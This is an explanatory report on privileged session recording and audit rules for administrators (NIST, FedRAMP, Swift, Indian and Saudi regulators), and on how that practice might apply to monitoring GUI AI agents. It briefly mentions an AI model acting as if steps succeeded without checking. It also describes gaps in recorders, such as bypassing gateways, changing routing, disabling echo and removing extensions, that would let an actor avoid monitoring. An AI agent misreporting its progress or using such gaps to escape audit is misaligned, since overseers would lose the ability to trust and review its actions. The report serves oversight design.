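# Privileged access session recording as a model for auditing GUI agents

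## What are privileged session recording and GUI agents?

Privileged session recording keeps a replayable record of what an administrator does on a computer system between logging in and logging out. Organisations use it to supervise people whose accounts can change or destroy things that ordinary accounts cannot. A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms that a person would use. It receives screenshots and issues clicks and keystrokes. Since these agents can now work in the same software as administrators, the methods for auditing administrators might also work for agents.

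### Privileged accounts and the tools that guard them

A privileged account, such as an administrator's, can change systems or data in ways ordinary accounts cannot. Its holder may be able to create and delete other users, install software, switch off security controls or copy a whole database. *Privileged Account Management for the Financial Services Sector* (Waltermire, Conroy and colleagues, 2018), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts accounts that reach payment systems, accounting systems or a company's social media. The guide describes outsiders who steal such accounts and, less often, disgruntled employees who abuse them. It also describes well-meaning staff who cause serious disruption by mistake, so supervision is useful even when nobody suspects bad faith.

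Administrators usually manage machines remotely. For Windows machines, they commonly use the Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP), which sends a picture of the remote desktop to the administrator's screen and carries mouse movements and keystrokes back. For Linux servers and much network equipment, they use Secure Shell (SSH), an encrypted connection to a text terminal where they type commands and read the output. A session is one login over either kind of connection, from start to finish.

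Privileged access management (PAM) tools hold privileged credentials, grant their use and supervise the sessions in which people use them. (NIST expands PAM as "privileged account management".) Typically, an administrator logs in to the PAM system under her own name and requests access to a particular server. If policy allows it, the system opens the connection with a password that it keeps in its vault and never shows her. Her session often has to pass through a session gateway, a server that sits between her and the target machine and records the session.

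PAM systems control the account in one of two ways, according to Waltermire and colleagues. Some raise the privileges of the administrator's personal account for the length of the session. Others keep a pool of privileged accounts that several authorised people share. Sharing makes the PAM system's own records much more important, because the target machine's log then records only the shared account's name, and someone has to work out who was using it.

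### What a recording adds to an event log

Nearly all business systems keep an event log, which lists discrete events such as logins and file changes but does not record the content of the session. Under NIST's requirements, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, each entry must include the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. A session recording is a replayable record of one login session. It contains the screen or terminal output, the input, and details such as the user, machine and time.

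Suppose an administrator of a company's mail system adds a rule that forwards the finance director's messages to an outside address. The event log records in one line that the account changed a forwarding rule at a certain time. That line would look the same if the director had asked for the change. The session recording shows that the administrator first opened the director's mailbox and read two messages, then typed the outside address and clicked past a warning. The recording may not reveal the motive, but it gives a reviewer far more evidence.

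NIST treats session recording and event logging as separate. Its session audit control, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, calls for the ability to record or view the content of a user's session in addition to event logging.

Text terminals have the same gap. Sudo is a Unix program that lets a permitted user run commands with the powers of root, the account that controls the whole machine. Before version 1.9.8, sudo's log could show that a user had opened a root shell (a prompt for typing further commands), but not what the user did in it. The sudo project (Sudo, 2022) published an example of filling this gap with auditd, the usual Linux auditing service. One session of under seven seconds produced entries with serial numbers from 384 to 410. Most came from sudo's own bookkeeping and from scripts that run whenever a shell starts. Of the entries printed in the example, only one recorded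 a command the user had typed, which displayed the machine's list of accounts.

More detailed logging captures more of what a user does, but not everything. Auditd and sudo's newer log of individual commands both miss commands built into the shell. A session recording captures these, and it also shows a user deleting files inside Midnight Commander, a file manager that runs in the terminal. But a malicious command that starts automatically from a profile script may never appear on the screen, and then only the log will help. The sudo project therefore advises administrators to keep both, though it acknowledges that watching recordings is boring and slow and that users can still subvert them.

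Recorders also differ in how much typing they keep. Sudo stores keystrokes only if an administrator turns this on separately, because keystrokes can include passwords. Citrix's *Session Recording 2112*, documentation for a product that records Windows sessions, describes recording mouse activity and the "visible output of keystrokes", meaning what appears on the screen as a result of typing.

### Where the practice came from

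Today's products draw on three older lines of work, the first of which concerns terminals. In 1979 Berkeley Unix gained a command, `script`, that copies whatever a terminal displays into a file. Users start it themselves, so it is of little use for supervising anyone. In January 2001 a sudo user complained on the project's mailing list that he could see when someone opened a root shell but not what they did in it. Kaempen (2001), in *sudo logging*, replied that sudo was working correctly, since it was meant to log the command it ran, and suggested archiving the user's shell history instead. Miller (2010), in *sudo 1.7.3b3 available*, announced a test version that could log a command's input and output and replay them.

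By default, those recordings were stored on the same machine where the user had just had full privileges. Sudo (2020) presented a service that sends them to a central server, where local users cannot delete them to hide what they did. When the service is enabled, sudo by default does not run commands if it cannot reach that server.

The second line of work began with virtual desktops. Citrix sold software that ran Windows applications on central servers and sent only the picture to employees' screens, so the server was a convenient place to record it. ITWeb's *Citrix application delivery infrastructure adds SmartAuditor technology to aid regulatory compliance* (2007), a company announcement, describes a feature that saved screen activity as small, digitally signed and time-stamped video files. Customers could set it to record according to the user's role, the application or the sensitivity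 of the transaction. Citrix aimed it at firms under regulatory pressure in fields such as healthcare and finance. The feature worked with any Windows application without modification, so customers did not have to rely on the application's own logs.

Early recordings of this kind were hard to use. Petri's *Product Overview*, which compares SmartAuditor with a competing product, likens SmartAuditor to a security camera pointed at the screen. The software stored the user's name, the application, the date and the time, but had no information about what happened in the recording, so an auditor looking for one event had to watch the video. Later products added a searchable index of text drawn from recordings, such as keystrokes, commands, window titles and words read off the screen.

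The third line of development came from PAM. KuppingerCole, an analyst firm, traces the control of administrators' accounts to early mainframes, which already had some means of auditing administrative and shared accounts. Around 2009, vendors combined this control with session recording. A press release in Dark Reading (2009) announced that Cyber-Ark, a maker of password vaults, was adding a Privileged Session Manager to its suite. The product let administrators connect to a device without knowing its password, recorded the session, and stored the recording in the same protected vault as the passwords, where only authorized auditors could play it back. Cyber-Ark said customers could already tell who had accessed sensitive information and would now be able to tell what that person did with it.

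Okta's *Session recording*, documentation for a current privileged access management (PAM) product, describes a gateway that records individual SSH and RDP sessions. The gateway includes the time and the user's account in each file's name and signs the file so that an attacker cannot alter it without detection.

### How a GUI agent works

The AI model in a GUI agent has no direct connection to the computer it operates. It works through a harness, the code that passes it screenshots, carries out its actions and keeps its history. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, says that "your harness acts as the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The developer who builds the agent usually writes or assembles this code and chooses the machine it runs on.

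The work proceeds in a loop, which Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation, illustrates with a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop:

1. The harness sends the request to the model along with a set of permitted actions. Anthropic's current set has 17, among them clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and taking a screenshot.
2. The model asks for a screenshot, and the harness returns one.
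3. The model replies with a sentence of intent (it will open the web browser), a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, and a request for another screenshot.
4. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and sends the new picture back.
5. Model and harness repeat the exchange until the model replies without requesting an action, or until the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

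A step is often larger than a single click. A model can return a batch of actions, such as a click on a search box, some text to type and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order, stopping at the first failure. Only the screenshot has to return an image; the other actions can just return "OK". OpenAI now recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra write short programs that operate the interface, so one call can contain many clicks, with loops and conditions. Developers can still use the tool that returns separate mouse and keyboard actions. With either method, the model's screenshots only sample the session, so a window that opens and closes between two screenshots leaves no image unless something else is recording the display.

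The harness can record all this in an action trace, a structured log that gives each step's action, arguments, time and result, and often the model's stated reasoning. In Anthropic's sample messages, which show the raw material for such a trace, each requested action has an identifier, a name and arguments, and each result refers back to that identifier. The messages have no timestamps, so the developer has to add them.

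Without screenshots, a trace of this sort has much the same weakness as an event log. A reviewer who sees only "Left click at 512, 742" cannot tell whether the agent pressed Save or Delete, because the coordinates refer to a particular screenshot. With the screenshots attached, the trace comes much closer to a session recording. It may also include the agent's running statement of what it meant to do, which recordings of human administrators lack. Reviewers need to check that statement against the screenshots. Anthropic warns developers that its model, Claude, sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without checking the result.

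### Why compare the two

A GUI agent is comparable to an administrator in a remote desktop session because both receive a picture of a screen and send back mouse and keyboard input. A recorder that can capture this traffic for a person can in principle capture it for an agent. Both can also do real damage. OpenAI notes that computer use can reach the same sites, forms and workflows as a person can, and tells developers to treat this as a security boundary.

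Developers use GUI agents largely where a program offers no better way to automate it. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives third-party dashboards, admin panels and form-heavy workflows as examples of useful work done through web pages with no public programming interface. Such software often keeps poor logs, and if the agent works under an employee's login, even a good log will record the agent's actions under the employee's name. Citrix's customers had a similar problem in 2007 with applications they could not modify, and recording the screen was a way around it.

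Vendors designed session recording for human users, so it is unclear whether the practice will transfer to GUI agents. An organisation can also do some parts of it well and others badly, and those parts are capture, search, protection and review. CyberArk's *Session Monitoring and Recording*, a product page from the company that launched the 2009 suite, advertises all four, which is evidence of what vendors sell but not of how well it works. Capture means making the record, and for an agent, a trace and a series of screenshots may leave out something important. Search means finding the relevant minute among thousands of hours. Protection means preventing anyone from altering the record, including the person or system it describes, and keeping it from people who should not see it. Review means having a person or program check the record for signs that something is wrong.

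## Which financial and healthcare rules require sessions to be recorded?

Organisations can comply with many security rules for banks and government systems without recording sessions. The rules set three different requirements, which vendors' compliance pages often conflate. Some specify session recording. Others require a log of what privileged accounts do, which can be an ordinary event log. The least demanding require only that someone monitor those accounts, which may leave no lasting record of a session.

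In the case of the administrator who forwarded the finance director's mail, a monitoring rule requires her employer to have a person or program able to notice an odd change, while a logging rule requires it to have the one-line entry for that change. Neither rule requires the employer to keep the screens that show how she made it.

Among the provisions discussed below, session recording appears in only two places. One is a control in NIST's catalogue. Canada has adapted this control, but the US government's cloud programme omits it from its baselines. The other is an optional enhancement in the security framework of Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks.

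Many firms are also subject to other rules, including requirement 10 of PCI DSS 4.0.1 (the payment card industry's standard), the audit-controls standard under HIPAA (the US health privacy law), the New York financial regulator's Part 500, and SEC Rule 17a-4 on brokers' records. In the European Union, Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act contain logging duties. The provisions below do not establish whether any of these rules require recording, so readers would need to check the rules' current text, especially in healthcare, since none of the provisions below is specific to it.

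### The NIST audit family

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls written mainly for US federal systems, but it also influences financial regulation. India's central bank, for example, uses its definition of an audit trail. The catalogue leaves many values for each organisation to set, such as how often to review logs. It also contains far more controls than any one system has to implement, so whether a control is compulsory depends on whether it is in the baseline, the fixed list of controls for that class of system.

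FedRAMP is the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* lists all 56 controls and enhancements in the audit family, from a version of the catalogue that NIST last modified in May 2026, and marks which of three baselines include each one. Class B includes 10, Class C 16 and Class D 27. The other 29 are in none of the baselines, and they include AU-14, the session audit control, and both of its enhancements. A cloud provider can therefore meet every audit control in Class D, the longest baseline, without being able to record a session, so a customer who wants recordings has to ask for them separately.

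An organisation can adopt AU-14 without recording any sessions. The control requires the capability to do one or more of "record; view; hear; log" with the content of a user session, and the organisation selects which. If it selects only "view", it can watch sessions live and keep nothing. It also decides who may use the capability and in what circumstances, and it must consult legal counsel.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security publishes an adaptation of the same family with a discussion of each control. It says session audits can include monitoring keystrokes, tracking the websites a user visits and recording file transfers. Because session auditing can slow systems and networks, the Centre expects organisations to switch it on only in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a specific individual. PAM gateways, by contrast, record sessions routinely. Privacy is another reason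 for restraint, because Canadian departments need lawful authority to collect personal information in this way.

If an organisation waits for suspicion before it starts recording, it has no recording of any earlier incident. One of AU-14's enhancements partly addresses this by starting session audits automatically when the system starts, so that the record of the selected individuals is complete and harder to tamper with. FedRAMP does not assign that enhancement to any baseline either.

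All three FedRAMP baselines do require logging. An organisation must choose which events to log, explain why those events are adequate for investigating incidents afterwards, and generate records containing the basic facts about each event. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists the use of administrative privileges as a type of event worth logging, along with password changes and failed logins. It accepts that an organisation may build the ability to log every file access but leave it off most of the time to reduce the load on the system.

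Classes C and D also require any further information the organisation specifies. One Canadian suggestion is the individual identity of people who use a group account. This would show who used a shared administrator account, which the target machine's log does not.

AU-6, the control for reviewing audit records, is in every FedRAMP baseline. It requires an organisation to examine its records for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity, report what it finds and increase its reviews when the risk rises. But the organisation decides how often to review and what counts as unusual. FedRAMP treats this review as a form of vulnerability detection, so the programme's separate rules on detection and response apply to it. Classes C and D also require automated tools and analysis across different stores of records.

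One enhancement of AU-6 comes close to session recording for text terminals. It requires analysis of the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters, on a separate system that the administrators do not control. Without the parameters, a reviewer would know that an administrator deleted something but not what she asked to delete. This enhancement is not in any baseline either.

AU-9 covers protection. Every baseline requires organisations to guard audit records and logging tools against unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone on detecting any of these. The longer baselines go further:

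- Class C restricts the management of logging to a subset of privileged users. The Canadian discussion explains that administrators who are themselves under audit could otherwise inhibit it or alter the records.
- Class D includes that restriction and adds storage on a physically separate system, as well as cryptographic protection of the records' integrity.
- No class requires write-once media, or a second person's approval before anyone moves or deletes records.

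AU-5, which covers failures of the logging process, is similarly mild. All three baselines require an alert and leave any further action to the organisation. Under the Canadian discussion, the organisation may take no further action, or may overwrite the oldest records when storage runs out. No baseline includes the stricter enhancement that shuts a system down when logging fails, which is similar to sudo's default.

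The family also does not fix a retention period. AU-11, also in every baseline, requires organisations to keep audit records for a period they define, which must be long enough to support investigations and satisfy any other retention rules that apply to them. In Canada, a department that uses personal information in an audit record to make an administrative decision must keep that information for at least two years after its last use for that purpose, unless the person consents to its disposal. Before storing a record, departments should also remove personal information that the audit does not need. This is fairly simple with a field in a log but much harder with video of a screen, where a customer's details may appear in the same picture as the administrator's actions.

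Long retention is particularly difficult for recordings because they may become unplayable. An optional enhancement to AU-11 covers organisations' ability to retrieve old records, and the Canadian discussion suggests converting them to newer formats or keeping equipment that can read them. A bank whose recordings play only in one vendor's software would have to consider how to keep them playable before changing vendors.

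### Swift and the financial regulators

Swift's Customer Security Controls Framework applies to the systems that banks use to connect to its network. SECURITM, an online service that hosts copies of security standards, reproduces control 6.4 from the 2022 edition. The control lists session recording of "all activity conducted by privileged accounts on SWIFT secure zone servers" under "Optional Enhancements", so a bank may decline to do it. The secure zone is the protected part of a bank's network that holds its Swift systems. The wording is not ambiguous in the way AU-14 is, because it specifies recording all activity by every privileged account on those servers.

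The same control is stricter about ordinary logs. Banks must keep audit logs from a range of components for at least 12 months. They must also plan for log storage running out, though the suggested options include running in a degraded mode and ignoring some events.

According to Deloitte, each Swift user must attest to its compliance with the framework every year between July and December, supported by an independent assessment. Users therefore have more reason to take the framework seriously than they would a voluntary guide. The current edition, which Swift lists as CSCF v2026, has 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls. Because Swift revises the framework, a bank planning around the recording enhancement should check it in that edition.

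The Reserve Bank of India's *Draft Directions (RE-wise)* (2026) would require commercial banks to supervise staff with elevated access closely, log all their system activities and review those activities periodically. Banks would also need suitable systems to allow, manage, log and monitor administrative access to critical servers, databases and network devices. The draft's section on user access does not mention session recording. Elsewhere, the draft gives banks some discretion over the scope, frequency and storage of log collection, which they would decide after consulting all stakeholders.

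Under the draft, branches of foreign banks could depart from the paragraph on close supervision if the regulator accepted their explanation, but not from the paragraph on managing, logging and monitoring administrative access. Banks would also have to require, by contract, that the firms running cash machine networks for them capture logs of user actions, log and review work done directly on databases, and raise an alert when anyone changes the log settings. The alert would help because an administrator may be able to turn event logs off.

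India's securities regulator, SEBI, has a cybersecurity framework for brokers, exchanges and other firms. The copy hosted by the NSE, an Indian stock exchange, requires firms to review privileged users' activities periodically and to grant necessary access for a limited time under "stringent supervision and monitoring". Firms that allow remote desktop connections must restrict them to approved network addresses and a predefined period, require multi-factor authentication, and be able to log all activities. They must also log and oversee everything done by outside technicians who provide remote support.

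None of these provisions mentions a replayable record of the session. SEBI's framework does require firms to monitor and record physical entry to critical systems continuously, and the guidelines mention CCTV. For on-screen activity, the same access standards refer instead to review, supervision and logs.

Vendors read more into the framework. *SEBI CSCRF Access Controls*, a page from the identity software company Akku, lists "privileged access governance with session-level recording" among the framework's requirements. A firm could use recordings to meet the provisions on supervision and remote support, but it could also meet their wording with detailed logs and regular review. Logs cost less to store than recordings and expose less personal data. A buyer who relied on the vendor's summary might pay for recording, believing that the regulator requires it.

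Another vendor's page, hoop.dev's *Privileged Session Recording Under the NYDFS Cybersecurity Regulation*, makes a similar claim about New York. It calls session recording "no longer optional" and cites section 500.14(b) for a duty to monitor and record privileged access. Even if the vendor describes that duty correctly, to "record privileged access" need not mean recording sessions, because a log entry also records that someone had access. The page is poor evidence of what the regulation requires, and a firm should consult the regulation itself.

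The Saudi Central Bank (SAMA) framework's section on access calls for monitoring of privileged accounts but does not call for recordings or set a retention period. Under SAMA's *Cyber Security Operations and Technology*, financial firms should limit and monitor the use of "non-personal privileged accounts", meaning accounts that do not belong to one named person. Firms should keep the passwords confidential and change them frequently and at the end of each session. The same passage calls for individual accountability, which a PAM system's checkout log could supply. Elsewhere, the framework calls for firms to define which events they monitor and retain.

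### NIST's guide for financial firms

NIST came closer to describing session recording for banks in its 2018 draft guide, SP 1800-18. Waltermire and colleagues' design includes one component that monitors sessions for anomalous activity, logs it and raises alerts, and another that replays sessions for training, review and investigations. They tested combinations of commercial products in a laboratory to show that firms could build such a system with existing tools.

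NIST describes the guide's series as voluntary and without statutory authority, and does not promise that a firm following it will comply with any regulation. The design also makes recording optional. In the example for business applications, the server that opens the administrator's connection "optionally" monitors and records the session. The draft did not test whether software could find misconduct in the resulting data. The team left out user behaviour analytics, which looks for unusual patterns in what people do, because the laboratory lacked the data for it.

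Public comments on the draft by Waltermire and colleagues closed in November 2018, and NIST never published a final version. NIST stopped developing the draft in July 2022, according to a planning note that gives no reason. The draft is still useful for understanding how the parts of a PAM system fit together, but a firm cannot cite it as a current federal standard for recording administrators.

### When the actor is software

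Nearly all of these rules date from when administrators were people. Some still cover GUI agents, depending on whether the requirement applies to a person, an account or an action.

AU-10, the non-repudiation control, requires an organisation to have "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. On an ordinary reading, an agent that an employee runs to do her task is a process acting on her behalf. FedRAMP includes AU-10 only in Class D and specifies that the actions include at least adding, modifying, deleting, approving, sending and receiving data. Those actions cover most of what an agent would do in an admin panel.

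But the wording does not clearly require the evidence to show which of the two acted. Suppose the agent works under the employee's own login and deletes a customer's account. The log shows that either she or something acting for her did it, which may satisfy a literal reading of AU-10 but doesn't help an investigator who needs to know whether she clicked the button herself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security explains the control as protection against people who deny having sent a message or signed a document. With an agent, an employee can admit that the action came from her account and still deny that she took it or asked for it.

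Other controls in the family would help to distinguish agents from staff. The Canadian discussion of what belongs in an audit record mentions "user or process identifiers", so a log can include the agent's identity as well as the account. An enhancement to AU-10 requires organisations to bind information to the identity of whoever produced it, and to let authorised people look up that identity. No FedRAMP baseline includes this enhancement, so an organisation that wants to distinguish its agents from its staff will probably have to do so on its own initiative.

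Sessions can be harder to audit when the agent runs on an outside company's servers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that when a request crosses from one organisation to another, the first system often records the individual's identity and later ones record only that the request came from an authorised person. If the agent provider holds the detailed trace and the bank holds only a log of authorised requests, neither may be able to reconstruct the session alone. No FedRAMP baseline includes AU-16, the control on coordinating audit information between organisations.

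The financial provisions also differ in whether they would cover an agent. Swift's recording enhancement covers activity by privileged accounts, so it would apply to an agent using such an account as it does to a person. The Saudi category of non-personal privileged accounts also seems to fit an agent with its own login. In the Reserve Bank of India draft, the duty to log and review all activity covers "personnel", a word that does not naturally describe software. The neighbouring duty to log and monitor administrative access to critical systems is not limited to personnel. As the draft is worded, a bank could therefore have a weaker duty to supervise an agent than the employee it replaces, although it seems unlikely that the regulator intended this.

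In the design by Waltermire and colleagues, "PAM users may be human or systems, such as applications", and the PAM system connects and monitors them under the organisation's policies. An agent could in principle receive its own identity and pass through the same controls. However, the guide predates GUI agents, and its worked examples all concern human users.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it requires | Retention period | Does it name session recording? |
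|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AU-14, session audit | A capability to record, view, hear or log session content; in no FedRAMP baseline | The organisation decides, under AU-11 | Yes, as one of four options |
| NIST AU-2, AU-3 and AU-12, logging | Logs of events that the organisation selects; in all FedRAMP baselines | The organisation decides, under AU-11 | No |
| NIST AU-6, review | Review of audit records at a frequency the organisation sets; in all FedRAMP baselines | The organisation decides, under AU-11 | No |
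| NIST AU-9, protection | Protection of records from unauthorised access, change and deletion; in all FedRAMP baselines | The organisation decides, under AU-11 | No |
| NIST AU-10, non-repudiation | Evidence of who, or what process, performed specified actions; FedRAMP Class D only | The organisation decides, under AU-11 | No |
| Canadian adaptation of the NIST family | Broadly the same controls, with added privacy duties | As NIST, but at least two years after last use for personal information behind an administrative decision | Yes, as one of four options |
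| Swift framework, control 6.4 (2022 edition) | Audit logs, with recording of privileged accounts as an optional enhancement | At least 12 months for logs from a range of components | Yes, as an option |
| Reserve Bank of India, 2026 draft | Logging, monitoring and periodic review of privileged activity | Banks settle log storage after consulting stakeholders | Not in its section on user access |
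| SEBI cybersecurity framework | Periodic review of privileged users and logging of remote access | Firms follow other Indian laws and circulars | Not in its standards on privileged and remote access |
| Saudi Central Bank, section 3.3.5 | Limits on shared privileged accounts, and monitoring of them | None in that section | No |
| NIST SP 1800-18, 2018 draft | Nothing binding; a voluntary design, which NIST stopped developing in 2022 | No binding period | Yes, as an option |

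## Where does the recorder sit, and what does it capture?

The rules that mention session recording leave organisations to decide where to put the recorder. Vendors offer four places: a session gateway between the administrator and the server, the server, the administrator's computer, and the web browser. The choice affects what the recording contains and who could switch it off.

### The session gateway

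The administrator's computer connects to a gateway, which opens its own connection to the server. Because the gateway relays everything between them, it can record every keystroke and mouse movement sent to the server and every screen update sent back. Neither computer needs recording software, so a gateway suits equipment that cannot run any, such as many network switches.

A gateway can record only what passes through it. If an administrator starts a program that never opens a window, the recording shows the click or command that started it and perhaps nothing more. The recording also cannot show what she did with a file after copying it to her own computer. Some gateways do not record images of the screen. Delinea's *Session Recording Overview*, documentation for a PAM product called Secret Server, lists the product's RDP proxy among the tools that record keystrokes but not among those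 that record video.

A gateway is useful only if the network blocks direct connections. One Identity describes one way to ensure this in the manual for its gateway, Safeguard for Privileged Sessions 6.9.4. Administrators connect to the gateway, and the organisation sets its firewall so that the servers accept connections only from the gateway. Without the firewall rule, an administrator who knew a server's password, or who had used a recorded session to create a second account for herself, could connect directly and leave no recording.

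Alternatively, a router or firewall can redirect administrators' traffic to the gateway, so they do not have to change how they connect. This is easier to introduce but also easier to defeat. One Identity warns that a network administrator can disable monitoring, intentionally or not, by changing the routing rules, and that organisations need additional measures to detect this. Network administrators hold privileged accounts themselves, so this arrangement relies on some of the people it monitors not to disable it.

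### Software on the target machine

A recorder on the server can collect information from the operating system as well as the screen. Citrix's *Log events*, part of the manual for its Windows recorder, describes logging program starts and stops, the web pages the user visits, and changes to user accounts and system settings. The recorder keeps the full command line for each program that starts. It also logs RDP connections from the recorded machine to other machines, which is useful because an administrator can use one server to reach another.

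Among Delinea's products, only the software on the target machine records which processes ran. Delinea calls this software an agent, though it is not an AI agent. An organisation can set it to record every session, including those of people who bypass the PAM system or log in at the server's own keyboard. This covers direct connections that a gateway would miss, but only on machines where the software is installed.

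The weakness of this position is that an administrator controls the machine the recorder runs on. Citrix, for example, has a feature that lets a program blank out part of a recording while sensitive information is on the screen. Someone must first enable it in the recorder's settings on that machine, but local administrators then have permission to use it by default. The recorder logs each pause and resumption, so a reviewer would know that part of the session was missing but could not see what happened in it. Someone with full control of a machine can often stop its programs, so another system needs to raise an alert when a recorder stops sending data.

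### Software on the user's own machine

Delinea's basic recording runs on the administrator's computer. She opens the connection through a launcher, which takes a screenshot every second and combines the screenshots into a video. If she looks up the credentials and connects manually, the launcher cannot record the session properly. It also records only the first session when a terminal program opens several in tabs.

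A recorder in this position can follow data after it leaves the server. Bravura Security's *Session monitoring*, the manual for another PAM product, gives the example of an administrator who downloads a sensitive file. A recording of her whole desktop would show whether she looked at the file and deleted it, which is normal in troubleshooting, or copied it to a USB drive.

Bravura Security's product records only the window of the privileged session by default, to protect the privacy of people who work from personal computers. It does not record other programs started from that window. Clipboard capture, if switched on, still covers the whole computer, so it could pick up a private message that the administrator copied during the session. The product can also take webcam pictures, in case someone accused of misconduct says that a thief was using the account, but Bravura Security notes that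 most corporate privacy rules prevent this.

The user has physical control of this recorder, so the vendor has to deter interference. If she tries to interrupt the recording, Bravura Security's software disconnects her from the privileged account and raises an alarm. It also does not open a session if it cannot reach the recording server. If the link to the server fails during a session, however, the default is to let the session continue. An administrator who could block that link might therefore be able to carry on unrecorded, unless the organisation had changed the setting. This casts doubt on the manual's conclusion that recordings have no gaps.

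### The browser

Administrators do much of their work in web pages, and some vendors record it in the browser. Fortinet's *Admin session recording 7.2.2* describes a browser extension that records video of web sessions and uploads it to the PAM server. A separate program on the same computer records sessions in ordinary desktop software. A supervisor can watch either kind of session live and disconnect the user.

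An extension records only the browser in which it is installed. A user could avoid recording by opening a different browser or removing the extension, unless the organisation had blocked these actions. Fortinet's extension also fills in passwords, which discourages users from removing it because they might be unable to log in without it.

An isolated browser avoids some of these problems. It runs on a separate server and sends the user only a picture of the page, so the user has no extension to remove. Keeper, a PAM product with such a browser, makes only graphical recordings of these sessions, but it also keeps a text record of SSH sessions, according to its *Session Recording & Playback* documentation. As with a gateway, the organisation has to stop people from logging in to the same website without the isolated browser.

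### What the recorder keeps

Recorders collect several streams of data, and organisations can usually switch each one on or off.

| Stream | What it shows | A common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Screen updates or video | What the user could see | Background work that displays nothing |
| Keystrokes | What the user typed, including text she later deleted | Commands that she pasted |
| Mouse events | Where she moved and clicked | What she clicked on, unless there is a picture |
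| Clipboard | What she copied | Citrix logs that someone copied text, but not the text itself unless an administrator changes a setting |
| Window titles | Which program or document was in front | What she did inside the window |
| Processes started | Which programs ran, sometimes with the full command | Actions inside a program that is already running |
| Files transferred | What moved between the server and her computer | What happened to the file afterwards |

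Bravura Security recommends capturing at least the video, the keyboard and the clipboard. An administrator can paste prepared commands into the session without any keystrokes, so a reviewer with only the keyboard record would not see them.

Terminal recorders often deliberately leave out some typing. A terminal normally echoes, or displays, each character as the user types it. A program that asks for a password turns echo off so that nobody nearby can read the password. SIMP's *Session Audit*, documentation from an open-source project for managing Linux systems, describes two recorders, Tlog and pam_tty_audit, that do not record typing while echo is off.

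This rule protects passwords only if every program turns echo off when it asks for one. SIMP warns that if a script leaves echo on, the password will end up in the audit log, and it urges administrators to fix such scripts. A user could also hide a command by turning echo off herself. These recorders would not keep the command as input, though its output might still appear.

### Protocol streams, video and single pictures

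A remote desktop protocol sends instructions for updating the screen, such as drawing an image at a particular position. A recorder can store those instructions with their timing and replay them later, or it can turn them into ordinary video. Apache Guacamole, an open-source gateway that displays remote desktops in a web browser, supports both. Guacamole's *Viewing session recordings in-browser* recommends replaying the original stream because converting it to video takes a lot of computation and often produces a larger file. A reviewer can also replay the stream while the session is still running.

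Apache Guacamole's manual page *guacenc* describes the converter as a Guacamole client that reads a recorded stream from a file instead of a network connection and draws the result into a video. The default video is 640 by 480 pixels, which could make small text on a modern desktop hard to read. Anyone who kept the stream can convert it again at a larger size, but the lost detail cannot be recovered from the video alone. The manual page *guaclog* describes a companion program that extracts the user's input from the same kind of file and writes it as readable text.

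Almost any computer can play video, but a stored stream needs software that understands the protocol, which makes it harder to keep old recordings playable. A stored stream may also be incomplete. Apache Guacamole's *libguac 1.6.0*, a reference for programmers, lists screen output, mouse movements and keys as separate recording options. A video made from the stream has no cursor if the mouse data wasn't recorded.

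Recorders also differ in how often they capture the screen. A stored protocol stream is continuous, since it holds every update the server sent. The products from Delinea and Bravura Security take a picture every second by default, so they could miss a warning shown for only half a second. A recorder can also take a picture only when something happens, such as a click or a new window. This saves storage and gives the reviewer a picture for each action, but it misses any change that does not trigger a picture, such as a message that arrives while the user is idle.

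Storage is a major reason to take fewer pictures. Bravura Security estimates that recording 100 IT staff for eight hours a day would take about 24 terabytes a year at 10% screen activity. Its formula for megabytes per minute is N × (0.5A + 2.2), where N is the number of sessions and A is the percentage of screen activity. The worked example enters 10% as 0.1, so activity barely affects the result, although the manual describes storage as strongly related to activity. Entering 10 instead would give about 76 terabytes. A buyer would get a better estimate by measuring some routine sessions, as the manual also suggests.

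### When attackers take over the access system

Putting every privileged session through one system makes that system valuable to attackers. In August 2026, a suspected Chinese espionage group broke into BeyondTrust Remote Support, a product that IT staff use to control other computers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits BeyondTrust* (2026) explains that a previously unknown flaw let the attackers upload files of their choice to the appliance, the dedicated machine that runs the product.

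Coker (2026), in *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw*, reports that the attackers next installed a hidden program for sending commands to the appliance, then gained root control of it and access to every credential it stored or passed on. They changed a compromised account's permissions from "No Access" to "Administrator", which let them open remote sessions on the machines in the appliance's list. They also deleted system, web server and application logs to avoid detection.

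*Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited the flaw on 29 August, 29 days before BeyondTrust received its first warning on 27 September. The company released a patch on 8 October.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers used a compromised key for the cloud service of Remote Support, a BeyondTrust remote access product, to reach 17 customers, including offices of the US Treasury, in December 2024. In February 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run code without logging in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability affecting BeyondTrust* (2026) lists both Remote Support and its sister product, Privileged Remote Access, as affected.

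These cases show that a gateway should not hold the only copy of its logs and recordings. Coker's account mentions deleted logs, not deleted recordings, but an attacker with root control could probably delete any recordings stored on the same machine. Copies on a separate system that the gateway's administrators cannot alter would limit the damage. The cases do not show that organisations would be safer without a gateway, since administrators would then keep passwords in many other places and leave fewer records.

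### Where to record a GUI agent

A GUI agent's harness is in roughly the same position as software on the administrator's own computer, because the clicks and keystrokes start there. It can capture information that no other recorder can: the exact action the model requested, any reasoning it gave, and the screenshot it had received when it chose the action. Suppose a dialog box opens just after the screenshot is taken, putting a "Delete" button where a harmless one had been, and the agent clicks it. A video of the desktop would show the click on "Delete", but only the harness's record would show that the button wasn't in the model's screenshot.

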